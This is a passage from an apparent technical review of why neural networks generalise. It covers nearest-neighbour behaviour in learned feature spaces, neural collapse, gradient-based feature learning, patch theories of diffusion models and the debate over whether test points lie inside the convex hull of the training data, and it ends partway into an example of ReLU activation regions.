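If accuracy depends so heavily on the features, the use of neighbours may explain little of it. On CIFAR-10, the exact-fit Gaussian kernel that Zhang and colleagues applied to raw pixels classified 54% of the test images correctly. Cohen and colleagues trained a Wide-ResNet on the same dataset and looked up each test image's nearest training example in the last feature space. That example had the right label 95.24% of the time, and the network was right 95.22% of the time. The kernel method isn't a neighbour vote, but it also compares images only by distance, so most of the gap probably comes from measuring distance between learned features instead of raw pixels.

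Chen and Shah warn that a poor choice of feature space or distance can make nearest-neighbour prediction impossible. Training determines both in a neural network, so we still need to know why new examples of cats end up near the training examples of cats.

### Why distance in pixels fails

If we know only that the target function has a limited slope (α = 1 in the bounds for exact-fit rules), the best mean squared error that any method can guarantee falls as *n*^(−2/(2+*d*)). Halving that error therefore takes 2^((2+*d*)/2) times as much data, which is 64 times as much in ten dimensions and 2⁵¹ times, or over two quadrillion, in a hundred.

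Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux, in *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines*, explain the problem as a trade-off. A kernel of width σ averages over roughly *n*σ^*d* examples, and its expected error has the form

*C*₁/(*n*σ^*d*) + *C*₂σ⁴.

As with weighted neighbours, the first term is the noise left after averaging, and the second comes from the distance to the examples. In high dimension, σ^*d* falls so quickly as the kernel narrows that almost no examples are left to average. The best width is proportional to *n*^(−1/(4+*d*)), and the error then falls as *n*^(−4/(4+*d*)). This rate is faster than the one above because it assumes a smoother target, but halving the error in a hundred dimensions still takes 67 million times as much data.

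Bengio and colleagues add that if the data lie on a smooth surface inside the input space, *d* is the dimension of that surface. Natural images may therefore be much easier to learn than you would expect given their thousands of pixels, but the raw-pixel kernel still did poorly.

A low dimension does not help much if the labels change often from place to place. Bengio and colleagues studied functions of the form

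*f*(*x*) = *b* + Σᵢ αᵢ exp(−‖*x* − *x*ᵢ‖²/σ²),

which have one term for each training example *x*ᵢ that the method uses. Along any straight line, a function with *k* such terms can cross zero at most 2*k* times. If a line through the input space crosses the border between two classes 2*k* times, the method therefore needs at least *k* training examples, however regular the pattern is.

Their main example is parity, which labels a string of *d* zeros and ones by whether the number of ones is even. They proved that a sum of equal-width Gaussians centred on the strings needs at least 2^(*d*−1) terms to label every string correctly. For 20-bit strings, that is 524,288 terms, half the number of possible strings.

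The one-bit case shows the idea of the proof. Without the constant *b*, *f*(0) = α₀ + γα₁ must be positive and *f*(1) = α₁ + γα₀ must be negative, where γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the similarity of the strings 0 and 1. This requires one positive and one negative coefficient, so both strings need a term. Each extra bit pairs every string with a partner of opposite parity, and the same argument applied to the pairs shows that every string needs its own term. With the constant *b* restored, at least half of the terms are still needed.

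The nearest-neighbour rule does even worse on parity. The closest strings to any given string differ from it in one bit, so they all have the opposite label. With 20 bits, the rule would misclassify a string even after training on all 1,048,575 others. If each string is instead represented by the number of ones in it, there are only 21 possible values, and the rule makes no errors once it has seen one example of each.

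Parity is a toy problem, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, though they argue that similar difficulties arise for smooth functions with many variations. Their theorem also requires the Gaussians to be centred on the strings. If the centres can be anywhere, *d* + 1 Gaussians are enough. The proof doesn't imply that a network trained in the ordinary way would learn parity, but it does show that a method that relies on raw distance can fail to learn a function that is simple to describe.

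### Neighbours from layer to layer

Cohen and colleagues conjectured that a network generalises by learning a distance under which a neighbour vote works well. To test this, they took votes among the nearest training examples at successive layers of two trained networks, a Wide-ResNet and LeNet, a much smaller image network. The vote became more accurate with depth. For handwritten digits it was already good at a fairly early layer of the Wide-ResNet, while CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 needed later ones. (The pattern was less regular in the ResNet18 that Dong and colleagues tested.)

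They also took votes before training began, and the vote was about equally accurate for the Wide-ResNet, LeNet and a network with a single hidden layer. The deeper architecture's advantage appeared only during training.

The number of neighbours hardly mattered in the trained Wide-ResNet:

| Neighbours in the vote | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.24% | 78.91% |
| 30 | 95.25% | 78.97% |
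| 150 | 95.25% | 78.97% |
| 1,000 | 95.24% | 76.58% |
| The network itself | 95.22% | 78.99% |

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, and a vote among the 1,000 nearest training images was as accurate as copying the label of the closest one. Accuracy dropped only on CIFAR-100, which has 500 training images per class, so a vote among 1,000 must include other classes. The images evidently form one clump per class. A new image's label depends on which clump it falls in, and the order of its neighbours within the clump adds almost no information. This differs considerably from the idea that a network interpolates among a few close examples.

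Training can also produce a useless distance. In the random-label experiment by Cohen and colleagues, images with the same random label ended up close together. (An early version of their paper reported that the network and the neighbour vote still agreed on test images, but the final version contradicts this.) Networks can memorise in many ways, but *Neural Network Memorization Dissection* finds essentially one way in which they learn true labels. An explanation of generalisation therefore has to account for a distance that also works for images the network has not seen.

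### Neural collapse

The clumps tighten if training continues after the network has fitted every label. Papyan, Han and Donoho named this neural collapse. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, they followed three types of image network on seven datasets and found four changes in the last feature space. Let *h* be the features of an image, μ_*c* the average features of the training images in class *c*, μ the average over all classes, and *C* the number of classes.

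1. The features of every training image approach the average of its class, so *h* → μ_*c*.
2. The class averages end up equally far from μ and as far apart in direction as possible. The cosine of the angle between any two of the vectors μ_*c* − μ approaches −1/(*C* − 1), which for ten classes means an angle of about 96°.
3. The last layer's weights for class *c* become proportional to μ_*c* − μ.
4. The network gives an image the class whose average is closest to *h*.

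The nearest-average rule follows from the rest. For any image,

‖*h* − μ_*c*‖² = ‖*h* − μ‖² − 2(*h* − μ)·(μ_*c* − μ) + ‖μ_*c* − μ‖².

‖*h* − μ‖² is the same for every class, and so is ‖μ_*c* − μ‖² when the averages are equally far from μ. The average closest to *h* is therefore the one with the largest (*h* − μ)·(μ_*c* − μ). The last layer computes this same quantity, apart from a scale factor and a constant.

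Full collapse is the extreme case of the tidy clusters that make different last-layer rules agree. All the training cats are at one point, so none is a closer neighbour than any other.

Papyan, Han and Donoho argue that collapse improves generalisation. Test accuracy rose in 18 of their 21 combinations of network and dataset between the point where training error first reached zero and the end of training. But the median gain was only 0.35 percentage points, so the networks had most of their accuracy before this last phase began. A ResNet on CIFAR-10 went from 88.72% to 89.44%, and two of the three networks on ImageNet got worse.

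Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, object that collapse on training images need not carry over to new ones. If every new image landed exactly on the point of its correct class, one could obtain the best possible classifier from a network trained on ten images, which is not credible. They therefore also considered a weaker condition, under which new images land on some class point, right or wrong. In a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, the spread of features within a class fell almost to zero on the training images, but not on the test images under either condition. Their other combinations of network and dataset also showed no collapse on test images.

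The spread of features on training images and the spread on test images can move in opposite directions. As Hui and colleagues increased the number of CIFAR-10 training images from 12,500 to 50,000, the spread fell on test images and rose on training images. They caution that they stopped training at a fixed loss, and that with unlimited training the spread on training images should vanish for every dataset size. Their version of the collapse conjecture covers any training set with at least two labels, which would include sets with random labels. If so, a network trained on random labels can collapse perfectly on its training images and still do no better than chance on new ones.

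This is consistent with the finding that networks' predictions come to agree with the nearest-average rule on test images, because a test image can lie far from its class average and still be closer to it than to the other nine averages.

Collapse can also erase useful distances. Hui and colleagues trained a ResNet18 to tell animals from objects and then retrained it to recognise the eight original classes, such as cats, horses and trucks. The more the features had collapsed in the first task, the worse the network did in the second. Collapse seems to sharpen a separation that already exists between the classes, so the distance between them must come from something earlier in training or from the network's design.

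### Learning which differences matter

A good distance ignores differences that have no bearing on the label. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, propose a formula for how networks learn to do this. A layer with weight matrix *W* turns an input *x* into *Wx*, so the squared distance between two inputs becomes

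‖*Wx* − *Wx*′‖² = (*x* − *x*′)ᵀ *W*ᵀ*W* (*x* − *x*′).

The matrix *W*ᵀ*W* therefore determines which differences the layer stretches and which it shrinks. The proposal is that in a trained network

*W*ᵀ*W* ∝ (1/*n*) Σ_*p* ∇*f*(*h*_*p*) ∇*f*(*h*_*p*)ᵀ,

where *h*_*p* is the layer's input for training example *p*, and ∇*f*(*h*_*p*) lists how much the network's output changes per unit change in each entry of *h*_*p*. The right-hand side is the average gradient outer product. Roughly speaking, each layer stretches the directions to which the output is most sensitive.

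Suppose a mango's quality depends only on softness, and a model's output falls by 2 per unit of softness. The gradient is (0, −2) at every mango, so the matrix has a 4 in the entry for softness and zeros elsewhere. The new distance between two mangoes is twice their difference in softness, whatever their colour. Mango Q, at (0.9, 0.8), was closest to V, which is equally brown but hard. It is now closest to W, which is green and mushy.

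Removing irrelevant directions also weakens the curse of dimensionality. If a target has 100 inputs but depends on only ten directions, a method that finds those directions needs 64 times as much data to halve its squared error, rather than the 2⁵¹ times needed if all 100 mattered. Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Drusvyatskiy (2024), in *Linear Recursive Feature Machines provably recover low-rank matrices*, suggest that this may explain how neural networks seem to avoid the curse.

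Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained two networks to detect glasses in photographs of faces. They froze the first layer of one at its random starting weights and trained every layer of the other. Both fitted the training data equally well, but the fully trained network made far fewer test errors, and its first layer emphasised the pixels around the glasses after training. On four other face tasks, the correlation between the two sides of the formula was at least 0.97 in the first layer. Across 121 tabular datasets, the median correlation was above 0.85.

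These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because *W* appears on both sides of the formula. The output depends on *h* only through *Wh*, so if *g* is the rest of the network, then ∇*f* = *W*ᵀ∇*g*, and the right-hand side equals *W*ᵀ(average of ∇*g*∇*g*ᵀ)*W*. A matrix *W* with a few dominant directions tends to produce some correlation even if the proposal is wrong.

Kernel methods give a better test, since they have no such matrix. Radhakrishnan and colleagues built what they call a recursive feature machine:

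1. Fit a kernel method with an ordinary distance.
2. Compute the average gradient outer product *M* of the fitted function.
3. Fit the kernel method again with the squared distance (*x* − *x*′)ᵀ*M*(*x* − *x*′), and repeat.

This procedure reached the best results then known on two benchmarks with over 150 tabular datasets, so the gradients can supply a useful distance to a method that otherwise learns none. Whether ordinary networks learn their features this way is less certain, because Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved the formula only for special training schemes, such as training one layer at a time under particular conditions. *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026) still describes the link to trained networks as a proposed connection and analyses the simpler linear version of the method.

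The same mechanism can learn the wrong distance. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network to detect lipstick, and it classified 90.79% of test faces correctly. Replacing the lips in every test image with those of one person lowered accuracy by only 3.66 percentage points, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.22 points, almost to chance. The network had learned a distance based largely on eyes, presumably because eyes and lipstick were correlated in the photographs. A network that uses such a distance predicts well on new photographs from the same collection, but poorly on photographs where that correlation is absent.

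Another of their experiments separates the effect of the learned distance from that of the exact fit. They trained a network on 500 images of planes and 53 of trucks, each with a small star in the corner whose colour identified the class. The network soon fitted nearly all the training labels, but test accuracy stayed at about 80%. With further training, the fit to the training data barely changed, while the first layer gave more and more weight to the star and test accuracy rose to 99.38%. The star makes this case artificial, but the improvement is hard to explain without the change in features.

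Theorists have begun to put learned features into error bounds. Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry*, represent each input by the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, as the neural tangent kernel does, but they take the gradient after training. In the linear case, a direction of strength *m* in this feature space contributes

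(*m*/(*m* + λ))²

to the model's effective dimension, where λ is the penalty on large weights. Strong directions count almost fully and weak ones hardly at all. If the labels have Gaussian noise of variance σ², then replacing one label changes the prediction at that input by a mean square of at most 4σ²/*n* times the expected effective dimension. For nonlinear models, the effective dimension also depends on the curvature of the training loss, and the theorem needs an extra assumption about how training selects its solution.

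This bound can be small for a network with an enormous number of weights if training has compressed the features. However, Kharel and colleagues measure error on fresh labels for the same inputs, so the bound does not cover new images. It also takes the compressed features as given.

### Distance between small patches

Engineers build part of the distance into the architecture. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image, so it starts by comparing patches. This can help even when the filters are untrained. For example, Zhang and colleagues improved their kernel method by using random convolutional filters.

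The most precise account of what this design contributes concerns diffusion models, the image generators that repeatedly remove noise from a random starting image. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, begin with a puzzle. The best possible denoiser for a finite training set has an exact formula. If *x* is the current noisy image and *s*² the variance of the noise, the denoiser moves *x* towards a weighted average of all the training images *x*ᵢ, with weights proportional to

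exp(−‖*x* − *x*ᵢ‖²/(2*s*²)).

(This leaves out a factor by which the procedure shrinks the training images.) As *x* gets closer to one training image, that image gets more weight and *x* moves further towards it, until *x* becomes a copy of it. A perfectly trained generator would therefore only reproduce its training images, using a nearest-neighbour rule on raw pixels, but real generators produce new images.

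Kamb and Ganguli explain the difference by two limits on convolutional networks. Each output pixel depends only on a patch of the input around it, and the network treats a patch the same way wherever it is. The best denoiser under these limits applies the same formula to patches instead of whole images. Each pixel moves towards a weighted average of the centre pixels of training patches, with more weight on patches that closely match the pixel's surroundings. By the end, each pixel equals the centre of the training patch closest to its surroundings. The result is a mosaic in which different parts of the picture can follow different training images.

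Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and the other all white, and patches of 3 by 3 pixels. The whole-image rule can generate only these two images, while the patch rule can generate any black-and-white pattern in which every pixel has the majority colour of the 3-by-3 patch around it. The number of such patterns grows exponentially with the size of the image.

The theory predicts individual outputs. Kamb and Ganguli measured the patch size the trained networks used at each stage of denoising, put those sizes into the formula, and adjusted nothing else. They then gave the formula and the network the same starting noise and compared the finished images. The table shows the median *r*² for two standard architectures, where 1 is a perfect match.

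| Dataset | ResNet | UNet |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.96 | 0.90 |

For the UNet on faces, the best version of the theory matches patches only with training patches from the same position, which makes sense for images where eyes and mouths are always in similar places. The theory also reproduces the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. In the late stages of generation, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so a leg can form on one side of the picture without any information about how many legs there are elsewhere.

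Here a neighbour rule does predict what a trained network will do, case by case, using plain pixel distance. This works because the patches are small. A 5 by 5 pixel colour patch has 75 numbers, compared with 3,072 for a whole CIFAR-10 image. The training set also contains about 51 million patches but only 50,000 images.

The architecture does not fully determine the distance even here. The UNet's design allows it to use the whole image at every stage, but after training it relied on small patches in the late stages. Kamb and Ganguli had to measure the patch size because their theory doesn't predict it. The theory also fits less well when a network contains attention layers, which let distant parts of an image influence each other. For such a network on CIFAR-10, the theory's median *r*² was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the whole-image rule. Many of the network's outputs seemed to turn part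 of the theory's patch mosaic into a coherent object. These results are also limited to networks that generate small images, and nobody has shown that a classifier's predictions follow from a similar patch formula.

### Learning the distance without the examples

If the distance and the examples contribute separately, it should be possible to get them from separate data. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Baradad and colleagues did this in *Separating Knowledge and Perception with Procedural Data* (2025). They trained vision transformers, image networks built around attention, on abstract shapes and textures drawn by short computer programs. The training used no labels and rewarded the network for giving similar features to a picture and to its parts. They then stored the features of real, labelled photographs and, with no further training, classified each new photograph by a vote among the labelled ones with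 the nearest features.

The table compares the accuracy of this vote when the features come from different training images. Places is a collection of photographs of scenes.

| Images used to learn the features | ImageNet (1,000 classes) | Flowers | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 68.89% | 83.43% | 55.20% |
| Places photographs | 47.30% | 59.51% | 19.09% |
| Synthetic images (best version) | 37.88% | 75.20% | 27.08% |
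| None (random weights) | 1.84% | 11.18% | 1.93% |

The synthetic images contain no dogs or trucks, so all the information about what these look like and what people call them comes from the stored photographs. Still, with features learned from the synthetic images, the vote classified 38% of ImageNet images correctly, where guessing would give 0.1%. With SIFT, a hand-designed method for describing images, the figure was 3.08%. On flowers and birds, the synthetic images even gave a better distance than the Places photographs.

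Every row used the same stored photographs, so the accuracy differences come from the distance alone. The transformer with random weights gave almost no useful distance, which suggests that its architecture contributes little before training. By contrast, the random convolutional filters of Zhang and colleagues already helped a great deal, though the datasets and methods also differed.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also compared the distances with human judgement. People had looked at a reference image and chosen which of two others was more like it. The best features learned from synthetic data matched their choices 82.4% of the time, within a percentage point of the features learned from Places. Standard pixel-by-pixel measures barely did better than chance.

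The experiment shows that neighbours can give useful predictions once a reasonable distance is available. It doesn't show that ordinary classifiers work this way, since Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues built the look-up into their system. The distance learned from synthetic images also scored 31 percentage points lower than the one learned from ImageNet photographs, and the errors suggest a reason. In a photograph of a dial, the synthetic-trained network gave the hand and the face very different features, because nothing in its training images had shown the two as parts of one object. In such cases it often retrieved a photograph of something else with similar-looking regions.

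## Do test points lie among the training points at all?

Averaging over neighbours seems most natural when the new point lies between them, as mango P lies between U, V and W. Balestriero and colleagues claim that in more than about 100 dimensions, a new point almost never lies between the training points, meaning inside their convex hull.

### How many points it takes to surround a new one

To test whether a point *x* is in the hull of *N* training points, a computer searches for weights λ₁, …, λ_*N* such that

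λ₁*x*₁ + … + λ_*N* *x*_*N* = *x*, λ₁ + … + λ_*N* = 1, and every λᵢ ≥ 0.

This is a linear programme, a problem whose conditions are all linear equations or inequalities, and standard software either finds such weights or proves that none exist. For a CIFAR-10 image there are 50,000 unknown weights and 3,073 equations, one for each number in the image and one for the sum. For mango Q, at (0.9, 0.8), the only weights that satisfy the equations are 0.9 on V, 0.8 on W and −0.7 on U. The weight on U is negative, so Q is outside. Whenever no suitable weights exist, some flat boundary separates the new point from all the training points, as the line colour + softness = 1.2 does for Q.

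Balestriero and colleagues support their claim with a theorem that Bárány and Füredi published in 1988, about points drawn uniformly from a ball. As they state it, the probability that a new point falls in the hull of *N* training points tends to 1 as the dimension *d* grows if *N* is above 2^(*d*/2)/*d*, and to 0 if *N* is below. That threshold is about 51 training points for *d* = 20 and about 11 trillion for *d* = 100.

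The first number is far too small. At *d* = 7 the formula gives fewer than two points, but a hull in seven dimensions needs at least eight corners to have any volume. The original theorem concerns whether any of the *N* points falls inside the hull of the others. Only one has to, so this happens at a much smaller *N* than is needed for the hull to contain a typical new point.

In *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes*, Bonnet, Chasapis and colleagues (2018) proved thresholds for how many training points are needed before their convex hull contains most new points. As the dimension grows, the expected share of new points inside the hull tends to 0 for training sets well below the threshold size and to 1 for sets well above it.

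| Dimension | Formula quoted by Balestriero and colleagues, 2^(*d*/2)/*d* | Gaussian points, e^(*d*/2) | Points spread evenly over a ball, *d*^((*d*+1)/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 51 | 22,000 | 5 × 10¹³ |
| 100 | 1.1 × 10¹³ | 5 × 10²¹ | 10¹⁰¹ |

The Gaussian threshold follows from a new point's distance from the centre, which is typically about √*d*. Consider the flat boundary that passes through the new point at right angles to the line from the centre. Each training point falls beyond this boundary with a probability of roughly e^(−*d*/2). Until *N* reaches about e^(*d*/2), there is probably no training point beyond it, so the boundary separates the new point from the whole training set. The corrected thresholds therefore strengthen the case made by Balestriero and colleagues.

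They also simulated Gaussian data in low dimensions. In two dimensions, ten training points enclosed a new point about half the time, but in seven dimensions it took about 250 points to do so. Laura Ruis reproduced the experiment with published code in a blog post. As a shortcut, she drew a single training set for each setting instead of a fresh one for each of the 500,000 trials.

The number of training points needed depends on the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains all the data. Images may therefore not escape this problem, even though they vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. Balestriero and colleagues tested points along a curve, where a single number gives each point's position. The number of training points needed still grew exponentially as the curve wound through more dimensions. When they placed a four-dimensional Gaussian cloud in a space of five, six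 or seven dimensions, the number needed did not rise. Ruis found the same pattern in both cases, though with only 100 trials per setting for the curve.

### Images and their features

Balestriero and colleagues counted how many test images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet fell in the hull when they kept up to 147 pixel values per image, taken either from a central patch or from a blurred and shrunken copy. On all three datasets, the share fell exponentially as they kept more values, and became negligible long before they reached the full image. The share can't be higher for whole images than for patches, because if an image is a mixture of training images, each patch of it is the same mixture of their patches. Leaving out values can therefore move images into the hull but not out of it.

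They repeated the count on features. Each method below turns an image into 512 numbers, and they picked 10, 20 or 30 of these at random. The table gives the percentage of test images inside the hull for each method with 10, 20 and 30 numbers.

| Dataset | Random projection of the pixels (10 / 20 / 30) | Untrained ResNet18 (10 / 20 / 30) | ResNet18 trained on ImageNet (10 / 20 / 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
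| MNIST | 83 / 12 / 0 | 94 / 21 / 0 | 95 / 52 / 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89 / 41 / 15 | 88 / 23 / 0 | 92 / 21 / 0 |
| ImageNet | 81 / 48 / 22 | 91 / 30 / 3 | 90 / 26 / 1 |

The shares can only be lower with all 512 features. The table also shows that training does not reliably bring test images into the hull. On CIFAR-10 with 20 features, the hull contains 23% of test images for the untrained network and 21% for the trained one. Yet Bachmann and colleagues got far higher accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a trained ResNet18's features than with random ones, so the improvement did not come from enclosing more of the test images.

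In *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, Yousefzadeh (2021) measured how far each test image lies from the hull by finding the closest mixture of training images. For mango Q, the closest mixture is 0.55 V + 0.45 W, at a distance of 0.49. Every test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10 was outside the hull. The farthest CIFAR-10 test image was about 3,500 units away. For comparison, two CIFAR-10 training images are on average 4,838 units apart, and the hull is 13,621 units across.

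These distances are too large to be noise, since moving a test image to the hull visibly altered the object in it. But the hull is much closer than the nearest training image, and the nearest point in the hull can be a mixture of few training images. For one test image, it used only 26 of the 50,000. When Yousefzadeh shuffled the pixels, the test images were much farther from the hull. He writes of "orders of magnitude", but this cannot be true of the farthest images, because no two points in this pixel space are more than about 14,134 units apart. So real test images are related to the training images even though they lie outside the hull.

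Yousefzadeh concludes that image classification requires moderate extrapolation, within the scope of the training data. He does not claim that a classifier trained on shoes could recognise tumours. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* adds that extrapolation is negligible in tasks where deep learning has no advantage over simple models. This could be because deep networks are especially good at extrapolating, or because easy tasks have few dimensions, so the training data surround most new points and simple methods do well anyway.

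Whether a test image lies inside the convex hull of the training images in pixel space depends only on the images, so it cannot explain why one network generalises and another does not. Zhang and colleagues trained Inception networks on the same images with either true or random labels. The test images were also the same, and lay outside the same hull, but only the networks trained on true labels generalised.

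### A curved surface inside the feature space

Features do depend on the network, and Bonnasse-Gahot argues that Balestriero and colleagues looked at them in the wrong coordinates. He trained fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, each with 128 units in the last hidden layer. He then trained an autoencoder on that layer's activations. An autoencoder squeezes its input through a narrow middle layer and then reconstructs it. To find out how narrow the middle layer could be, he fed the reconstructed activations to the original network's unchanged output layer and measured accuracy on test images.

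The network needed only four to eight numbers in its middle layer to preserve its accuracy, and better networks needed fewer. With that many numbers, the vast majority of test images were inside the hull of the training images, but with sixteen, about half were.

The two sets of counts are compatible. Balestriero and colleagues found 81% to 95% of test images inside the hull with ten coordinates and 12% to 52% with twenty, close to what Bonnasse-Gahot found with similar numbers of coordinates. The researchers disagree about how many coordinates to use. Bonnasse-Gahot's autoencoder can follow a curved surface, whereas a hull in the full feature space includes every direction in which the surface bends. Yousefzadeh found every CIFAR-10 test image outside the hull in the 64 features before a ResNet's last layer, and took this as a sign that no low-dimensional space exists in which the network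 interpolates. However, the hull test only checks whether a test image is a weighted average of training images in those features, so it cannot rule out a curved low-dimensional surface.

A point can be outside the hull of the training points and still lie between its neighbours. Suppose 1,000 training points lie evenly around a circle of radius 1. Their hull is a polygon, and a new point on the circle midway between two adjacent training points is outside it, however many training points there are. But the new point is only five millionths of a unit outside the hull, and about 0.003 from the nearest training points. If each point is described by its angle, the new point lies exactly between its two neighbours. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) reconciles the two positions in the same way, treating most such cases as interpolation on the surface where the data lie.

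Balestriero and colleagues had anticipated this kind of reply. They took all 256 corners of an eight-dimensional cube, none of which is in the hull of the others, and drew them in two dimensions with eight standard methods. In the drawings, some corners appeared to lie among the others, so compression can give a false impression of interpolation. Bonnasse-Gahot's accuracy test answers part of this objection, since his compressed coordinates keep what the last layer needs to classify the images, but it doesn't show that they are the only suitable coordinates. A different autoencoder could bend the same surface differently, which would move some points into or out of the hull.

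We also learn little about the networks from his high counts. In ten dimensions, the training images enclosed 88% of CIFAR-10 test images even with an untrained ResNet18, so in four to eight dimensions, tens of thousands of training points will surround most new ones almost regardless of what the coordinates represent. The finding that so few coordinates are enough is more informative.

Bonnasse-Gahot concludes that hull membership is not the relevant criterion. In the sixteen-dimensional space, where about half the test images were outside the hull, distance to the nearest training image predicted correct classification better than hull membership did. Images far from the training data were more often misclassified even if they were inside the hull, and images just outside the hull but close to a training image were usually classified correctly. The effect of distance was stronger in better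 networks. Across his other networks and datasets, hull membership had no reliable effect. Distance predicted accuracy in all of them except under some distance measures in fully connected networks that did poorly on CIFAR-10.

He takes this as typical of interpolation. But an image that resembles both a cat and a dog will tend to land between the two clumps of training images, far from either, and almost any rule is more likely to misclassify it. Distance from the training images can therefore predict errors whether or not the network averages over neighbours.

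### What is left of the error bounds

These measurements matter for the bound that Belkin and colleagues proved for simplicial interpolation, because the bound's first term is a quarter of the probability that a new point falls outside the hull. On raw CIFAR-10 pixels that probability is practically 1, so the bound guarantees nothing better than always answering one half. Simplicial interpolation does in fact answer one half for every test image, so a network that classifies CIFAR-10 correctly is not doing simplicial interpolation among pixels.

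With ten features from the trained ResNet18, 8% of CIFAR-10 test images are outside the hull and the first term falls to 0.02. In Bonnasse-Gahot's compressed space, that term would be close to zero. The bound then depends on its other terms, which are small only if the simplices are small and the label probability changes slowly across them.

The corresponding bound for DeepNNK, which uses the hull in the kernel's feature space, is less informative. The similarity measure that Shekkizhar and Ortega used represents every image as a vector of length 1 in that space, so all the images lie on a sphere. As on the circle, a new point on a sphere is never inside the hull of the others unless it coincides with one of them. The bound's first term is therefore 1 for practically every new image, which is already the largest possible squared error for a probability. Their result for unlimited data still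 holds, because it requires only that the neighbours come arbitrarily close to the new point.

Belkin and colleagues' bound for weighted neighbours has the distance to neighbour *k* + 1, raised to the power 2α, in place of a hull term. A new point can be far outside the hull without affecting this bound, provided it has close neighbours, but in high dimension it usually has none. If 50,000 training points are spread evenly over a ball of radius 1, the one nearest the centre is typically 0.07 away from it in four dimensions, 0.26 in eight and 0.90 in a hundred. A guarantee based on neighbours therefore depends on a low-dimensional space as much as one based on the hull does.

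### Distance instead of the hull

Much of the dispute is about what "interpolation" means. If it means that new points lie in the convex hull of the training points, then image classifiers extrapolate in pixels and in their full feature spaces, and mostly interpolate in a suitably compressed space. Both sides agree that we can't infer a classifier's accuracy from any of these descriptions. Balestriero and colleagues end by asking for a geometric definition that fits generalisation better, and Bonnasse-Gahot proposes distance to the training data.

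Researchers who predict the forces between atoms had reached a similar view. *Exploring the robust extrapolation of high-dimensional machine learning potentials* (2021) reports accurate predictions for arrangements of atoms outside the hull, with errors that varied with the density of training points around the new arrangement. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) warns that in high dimensions a hull test would flag most points as unfamiliar. Recent theory also tends not to use the hull. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) describes interpolation as prediction where training data are dense enough, and *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) measures extrapolation by distance from the region where training data can occur.

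Any such distance still depends on the coordinates. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) trained a network to compute sin(*x*) for *x* between −π and π, and the network failed badly outside that range. An identical network given sin *x* and cos *x* as inputs had a relative error below 1% there. In the new coordinates, values outside the range land on the same circle as the training values. The example is nearly trivial, because one of the inputs is already the answer, but it shows that whether a point counts as far away depends partly on the modeller's choice of inputs.

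*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) represents inputs in coordinates that come from the network itself. These are the inputs' tangent features, the gradients behind the neural tangent kernel. A network trained on handwritten digits recognised seven of the ten printed digits fairly well and the other three poorly. Accuracy was higher for printed digits whose tangent features resembled those of the training images. This agrees with Bonnasse-Gahot's finding about distance, but it doesn't settle the question of cause either.

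For large language models, there seems to be no published count of how many new inputs fall in the hull of the training data. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) nevertheless predicts that these models fail whenever a task requires a combination of parameters outside the hull, and uses this to explain why a model could not generate realistic data for an electrical short-circuit experiment. The hull may be a fair stand-in for distance from the training data when there are only a few physical parameters, but the prediction is doubtful as a general rule because image classifiers routinely succeed outside the hull. *Into the danger zone* (2026) also shows that the hull does not limit every method, by proving error bounds beyond the region of the training data for certain very smooth functions.

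A language model given a point between two inputs does not necessarily average its answers to them either. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) took pairs of sentences and moved in steps between their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent their words inside the model. Every intermediate point is in the hull of the two ends, so an average of the two answers would always lie between those answers. In about 20% of cases, the probability of "yes" or "no" left that range by more than 0.05. No real sentence has these intermediate embeddings, and the two ends need not be training examples, so the experiment tests only whether the model's output behaves like an average.

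In two dimensions, language models can look much more like a neighbour rule. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) compared the predictions of Claude and Qwen on two-dimensional tables with those of standard methods, and distance-based methods matched both models most closely. The models performed worse with more dimensions, and the comparison covers only the two-dimensional tasks on which they did well.

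## How does a ReLU network divide its inputs into polytopes, and does the division predict generalisation?

A ReLU network's weights determine its activation regions, so the regions exist before training, whereas neighbour rules start from the training examples. Whether the regions help explain generalisation depends on how the network creates them and how training affects them.

### From on/off patterns to regions

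A first-layer unit with weights *w* is on where *w*·*x* + *b* is positive, so it switches at a flat boundary, which is a line if there are two inputs. An on/off pattern for the whole layer gives one linear inequality per unit, and the inputs that satisfy all of them form a polytope, which may extend to infinity. No unit switches inside the polytope, so the network is linear there.

Suppose a network judges mangoes with three hidden units:

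- *h*₁ = ReLU(colour − 0.5)
- *h*₂ = ReLU(softness − 0.5)
- *h*₃ = ReLU(colour + softness − 1.2)

Its output is *h*₁ + 2*h*₂ − *h*₃.

| Units that are on | Output in the region | A mango in the region | Its output |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | U (0, 0) | 0 |
| *h*₁ | colour − 0.5 | V (1, 0) | 0.5 |
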